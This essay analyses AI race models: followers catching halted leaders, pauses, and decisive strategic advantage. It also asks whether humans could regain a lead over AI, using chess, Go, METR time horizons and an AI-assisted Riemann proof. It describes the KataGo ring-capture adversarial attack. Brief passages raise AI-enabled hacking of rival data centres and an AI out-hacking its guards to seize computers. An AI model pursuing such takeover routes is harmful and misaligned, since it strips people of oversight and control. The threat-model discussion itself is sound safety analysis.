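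Companies with equal access to a model can still differ in how much they use it. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. The figure is rough, but a company that can run a million copies of an AI researcher will learn more than one that can run a thousand.

A follower could avoid the delay by stealing the leader's model. In the example, a follower that did this one month before *T* would jump from 3 to 12 at once. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites writers who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Spies shortened the American nuclear lead, but the Soviet Union needed only one working design. A thief in a fast AI race would have to keep stealing new models and would need enough computers to use them.

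### When the leader loses its place

*Agreements Have a Clock* combines research automation, computing power and copying in one model. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering work of building AI, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The same amount of computing power produces ten times as much research at 1 as at 0. As in Gan's model of three laboratories, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power.

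At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and three more to finish. On this path, a rival six months behind would trail by 0.06 points when the leader was at 0 and by 0.71 points when the leader reached 1.

The follower in Gan's model automates its research with its own AI and closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month by copying. As earlier sections explained, it would take 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Even with the same six-month starting gap, that time depends on what had been driving the follower's progress.

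| Share of follower's initial progress that comes from copying | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months |
| None, with half the leader's compute | 6.0 months |
| None, with the same compute as the leader | 4.4 months |

A follower gains less from copying as it gets closer to the leader, but its own research remains just as useful. If it is six months behind and has as much compute as the leader, it needs less than six months to reach the leader's current level, because it can do the same research with today's computers, while the leader had to use the smaller number available six months ago.

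For a follower that does no copying, Gan gives an exact formula. If it is *L* months behind, it catches a halted leader after

(1/γ) ln(1 + (1 − e^(−γ*L*))/κ)

months. Here γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, about 0.058 in the example, and κ is the follower's research capacity divided by the leader's. Since capacity rises with the square root of compute, κ is about 0.32 for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. Six months behind, it would need about 11.4 months. The formula contains nothing about how much AI helps with research, because both sides get the same help over the same stretch of capability.

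A leader can slow down a great deal and stay ahead, as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. In the main example, the follower's research is worth only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, so the leader can cut the share of its compute that goes to research from 50 percent to about 0.86 percent. If it cuts the share to 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

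In this model, a leader that loses first place can regain it. If the leader stopped for 36 months, the follower would pass it after 12 months. But the follower would then have nobody to copy, and the leader would restart with far more computers than it had when it stopped. The leader would still reach 1 first, at about month 40. Gan's leader can recover because its research is so much stronger than the follower's.

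These figures come from a scenario rather than from measurements. In the model, the follower cannot rent the leader's AI models for its research, and the leader does not copy the follower after losing the lead. Allowing either could change the result.

### A leader that pauses

A pause would be much riskier among the top American developers, which have similar amounts of compute and are often only weeks apart. Under Gan's formula, if the leader pauses, a rival one month behind with equal compute passes it in just under a month. This supports Anthropic's view, reported in The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*, that a pause by one company would mainly shift the lead to another.

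Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless called in September 2026 for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI then proposed that developers adopt common limits on capability and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their AI well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but thinks that limits based on pretraining loss alone would have drawbacks, partly because this loss does not reflect the later stages of training.

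Limits on all developers would change the race more than a pause by the leader alone. A leader that reached a limit would have to wait until it met the conditions for going further, while followers could keep advancing to the same point. If they got there before the leader met those conditions, its lead would disappear, however fast its AI could do research. The limits would work this way only if followers accepted them too and the leader could not secretly continue.

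### From a lead to a decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long its lead is compared with the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts hours or days, a project that is a few months ahead will probably complete it before any rival begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. If it lasts months or years, Bostrom thinks either could happen.

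With today's lags of weeks to months, the argument holds only if takeoff is fast or speeds up sharply near the end. In Gan's scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months, three times the follower's six-month lag, so both competitors are in takeoff at the same time for most of the race. But the leader covers the second half of the scale in three months, half the lag. The result of Bostrom's comparison therefore depends on which part of the takeoff matters.

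The leader would also have to turn a large lead in capability into power over its rivals before they caught up. Some fear that a state with far better AI could escape the threat of nuclear retaliation by finding and destroying an enemy's missile submarines or by building a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that rivals could defeat such plans with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Sceptics add that new weapons must still be procured and produced, which a better model may not speed up much. The United States did not gain control of the world in its four years as the only nuclear power, although it never tried to use its monopoly that way.

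The strongest reply is that the nuclear monopoly gave the United States one kind of weapon, while a leader in AI might improve many technologies at once. Some, such as hacking tools, need no factories. A three-month lead would probably be too short to rebuild an army, but it might be long enough to hack into a rival's data centers and slow its research. This would extend the lead, leaving time for weapons that take years to build.

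This route requires the leader to act quickly, keep control of its own AI and avoid provoking a war while a war could still hurt it. Rivals that expected the leader to try this might attack first. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

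## Whether humans could regain a lead over AI systems

The idea of a race, in which each competitor wants a prize for itself, does not describe people and AI systems well, because people build the systems, own the computers they run on and use or sell what they produce. When Claude gets better at mathematics, Anthropic loses nothing to Claude and may gain on OpenAI. The idea fits better if an AI system has aims its owners don't share, because the owners could then lose when the system gains.

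People who ask whether AI is "ahead" may mean ahead in skill at a task, in control of money, machines and authority, or in speed of improvement, and the answer can be different for each. A chess engine can beat any living player, but it has no money or authority, and it plays only when someone runs it.

### Chess after 1997

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. For a few years afterward, people still seemed able to match computers. Vladimir Kramnik drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches with other programs in 2003. But Kramnik lost 4–2 to a newer version of Deep Fritz in 2006. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

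Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human chess rating, 2,882, in 2014. Rating lists in the mid-2020s put the best engines at about 3,600. A gap of about 718 rating points means Carlsen at his peak would expect to score between one and two points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. This estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing each other.

The human rating record rose by only 31 points between Kasparov's peak in 1999 and Carlsen's, or about two points a year. If engines stopped improving today and the human record kept rising at that rate, people would need about 350 years to catch up. The calendar lag grows by almost a year every year, because engines passed the best players about two decades ago and the players have barely improved since.

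Human partners stayed useful to chess programs for longer. In a 2005 tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to examine and which program to trust. In a similar event in 2014, teams of people and engines won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42, at best a small advantage for the teams.

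Chess engines have improved a great deal since then, and a person who overrules one now is usually making a mistake. But it is hard to show that the human partner's contribution has fallen to zero. Correspondence players may use engines, and almost every game in their recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a slightly better team of human and engine cannot show its advantage in the results.

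### Go after AlphaGo

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, 4–1 in March 2016. The quality of professionals' moves, which had changed little for decades, then rose. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) by using a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than earlier new moves had been.

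Some of this improvement came from imitating the program. In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that professionals improved most in the early part of the game, and that their moves came to match the program's suggestions more often. Players can study openings at home, but later in the game they face positions they have never seen.

Meanwhile the programs improved much faster. On DeepMind's rating scale, its best program gained about 1,450 points in the 19 months after the match with Lee. Rating programs by their games against each other probably exaggerates that gain, but after any plausible correction it would still be much larger than the human improvement.

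People found a way to beat strong Go programs with help from another program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it.

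Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help against a KataGo-based program. The same attack worked on other strong programs.

KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. The repairs stopped some of the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat the three repaired programs 91, 81 and 78 percent of the time. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

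KataGo was still better at Go than Pelrine and would have beaten him in an ordinary game. But someone trying to stop an AI system from doing harm might need only one weakness that they could reliably exploit. Such a weakness might be harder to find than it was in KataGo, because Wang and colleagues' attacker could practise against an opponent that never changed and never detected the attack.

### Where people were still ahead in 2026

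METR measures AI systems by their *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

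Models did much worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success at such work is often vaguely defined or takes months to confirm, so developers find it harder to train models for it.

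The time horizon is uncertain. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March the tests had become so easy for the best models that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours had a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR also often had to guess how long the longest tasks would take a person. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time is more reliable, and changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

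Time horizons, even when correct, are a poor scale for measuring a gap. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

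Ordinary work may also be harder for AI than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's tests with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam's ratios imply that models could do real work with 80 percent reliability only if it would take a person no more than about 12 minutes at OpenAI or nine at Google. The forecasts for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. But people also fail at some of their work, and Naam's figures don't show how often they would have succeeded at these jobs. METR's tests also leave out people's failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler finds that counting them would raise the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

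### A proof and a record

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

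Alpöge contributed a good deal. He was working on a simpler problem that combined two quite different ideas, and he steered Claude towards a situation in the real problem where the same combination might work. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An older proof of a related result relies on counting the same root several times, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating this counting with a very long chain of operations called theta lifts, an idea Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians.

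Alpöge's collaboration with AI resembles chess in 2005, when a person who chose the right positions could still improve on the machine. But many other problems no longer needed a human partner. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a comparison between Alpöge's months of guidance and OpenAI's October release of 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt.

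The change was also strikingly fast. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had been unable to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found a related result while trying. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

In another part of number theory, people briefly lost a record and then regained it. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and its *rank* is the number of independent fractional solutions needed to generate infinitely many others. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* points out that people had taken 18 years to make their last advance in the record rank. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude beat the record in days by finding curves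 of rank at least 30 and 31.

On 17 October, the mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) announced that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li "have the record again", with a curve of rank at least 32. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* lists 32 independent solutions, so others can check the claim.

This is the closest people came to regaining a lead in 2026. Elkies had long experience with the search and had found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. But theHigherGeometer did not say whether the three had used AI, so they may not have worked unaided. Neither people nor AI systems had settled the deeper question of whether ranks can grow without limit.

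### Why the gap in skill would grow

People improve slowly, and each generation has to start again. It takes about 25 years to raise and train a mathematician, who then passes on only part of what they know. A developer can copy a trained model in minutes and run the copies day and night. When KataGo's developers improved its defence against the ring attack, everyone who downloaded the new version got the improvement at once, whereas each human player has to learn a new defence separately. Automating research could widen the difference by letting better models speed up the development of their successors.

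Copying also spreads weaknesses. Every copy of KataGo had the same blind spot, and so did several of its rivals. People with different training are less likely to all make the same mistake. This gives people a reason to keep checking AI systems' work, but it doesn't make them improve any faster.

The most hopeful argument that humans could regain a lead is that people can learn from AI, as Go and chess players have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then solved more such positions than before. Such learning narrows the gap in skill, at least until the program improves again.

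Whether humans could regain a lead also depends on whether they can understand what the AI has done. Torres reports that written versions of Alpöge and Claude's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* offers mathematicians a 265-page draft guide, but it still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. He wrote it with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. Someone also produced a much shorter version of the Lean proof within five days, so mathematicians may not need decades to understand it.

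Using AI can also make people worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22 percent of examinations, down from 28 percent before the clinics had the AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, but if the effect is real, AI's lead could grow because people lose skill as well as because AI improves.

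People can also use one AI system against another. Wang and colleagues did this in Go, and mathematicians do something similar when they check an AI-written proof with a much simpler program. Rubinstein could confirm that the proof was correct without being able to find or even follow it himself. This makes people far more capable, but it does not close the gap between a person and an AI system. It also works best where a computer can check the answer. For an argument about ethics or a plan for a research programme, people would have to trust the second AI system's judgement, and both systems might have learned the same mistakes.

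Humans can use control over chips, electricity and the law to limit what AI systems do with a lead in skill, though this doesn't narrow the lead itself. Chess organisers ban engines from human tournaments, which is why people can still make a living from a game that machines play better. Governments could likewise reserve some decisions for people, or restrict how much computing power AI systems get. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) stated that people still set the company's research priorities and decided whether to deploy its systems.

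Such authority gives people less control if they can't judge what they are approving. A manager who accepts every recommendation because the AI is usually right can still refuse, but the AI is in effect making the decisions. Control can also depend on skill more directly. An AI system that was better at hacking than the people guarding it might be able to take control of computers they own.

### What the race models would require

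In the equation for the gap between leader and follower, the gap can keep growing if the follower can absorb only a limited amount. People have such a limit, and an AI system's methods may become harder to understand as it improves. Publishing its methods would not help, because the obstacle is people's ability to use them.

To leapfrog AI systems, people would have to become the favourites to finish a task first, without relying on an equally good AI system. Pelrine briefly did this against one program. To do it across many tasks, people would probably need a new way to increase their abilities. Bostrom considers selecting embryos for intelligence. In a 2014 paper, he and Carl Shulman estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos might add about 11.5 IQ points, under favourable assumptions. The children would take about 20 years to grow up, and AI systems would have improved in the meantime.

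Go player Lee Sedol's retirement in 2019 is a famous illustration of the theory that followers give up. He explained that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an AI opponent he could not beat. Most professionals kept playing because tournaments still offered prizes to the best human player. In the terms of the race models, they were competing for a separate prize that machines could not win.

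The models' most serious flaw here is their assumption that the leader chooses its own speed. People choose how fast AI systems improve by deciding how much computing power to devote to them and whether to train the next one, and no firm in a patent race has that control over its rival. But people do not make these decisions together, and rivalry among companies and states could prevent them from using this control, which is their greatest advantage over AI.

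A pause in AI development that everyone observed would stop AI progress from widening the gap, but people would still be far behind in chess, and perhaps soon in mathematics. The pause would give them more time to find weaknesses, improve their methods of checking and decide which powers to keep for themselves. If an AI system had aims of its own, people would also have to discover this while they could still switch it off.
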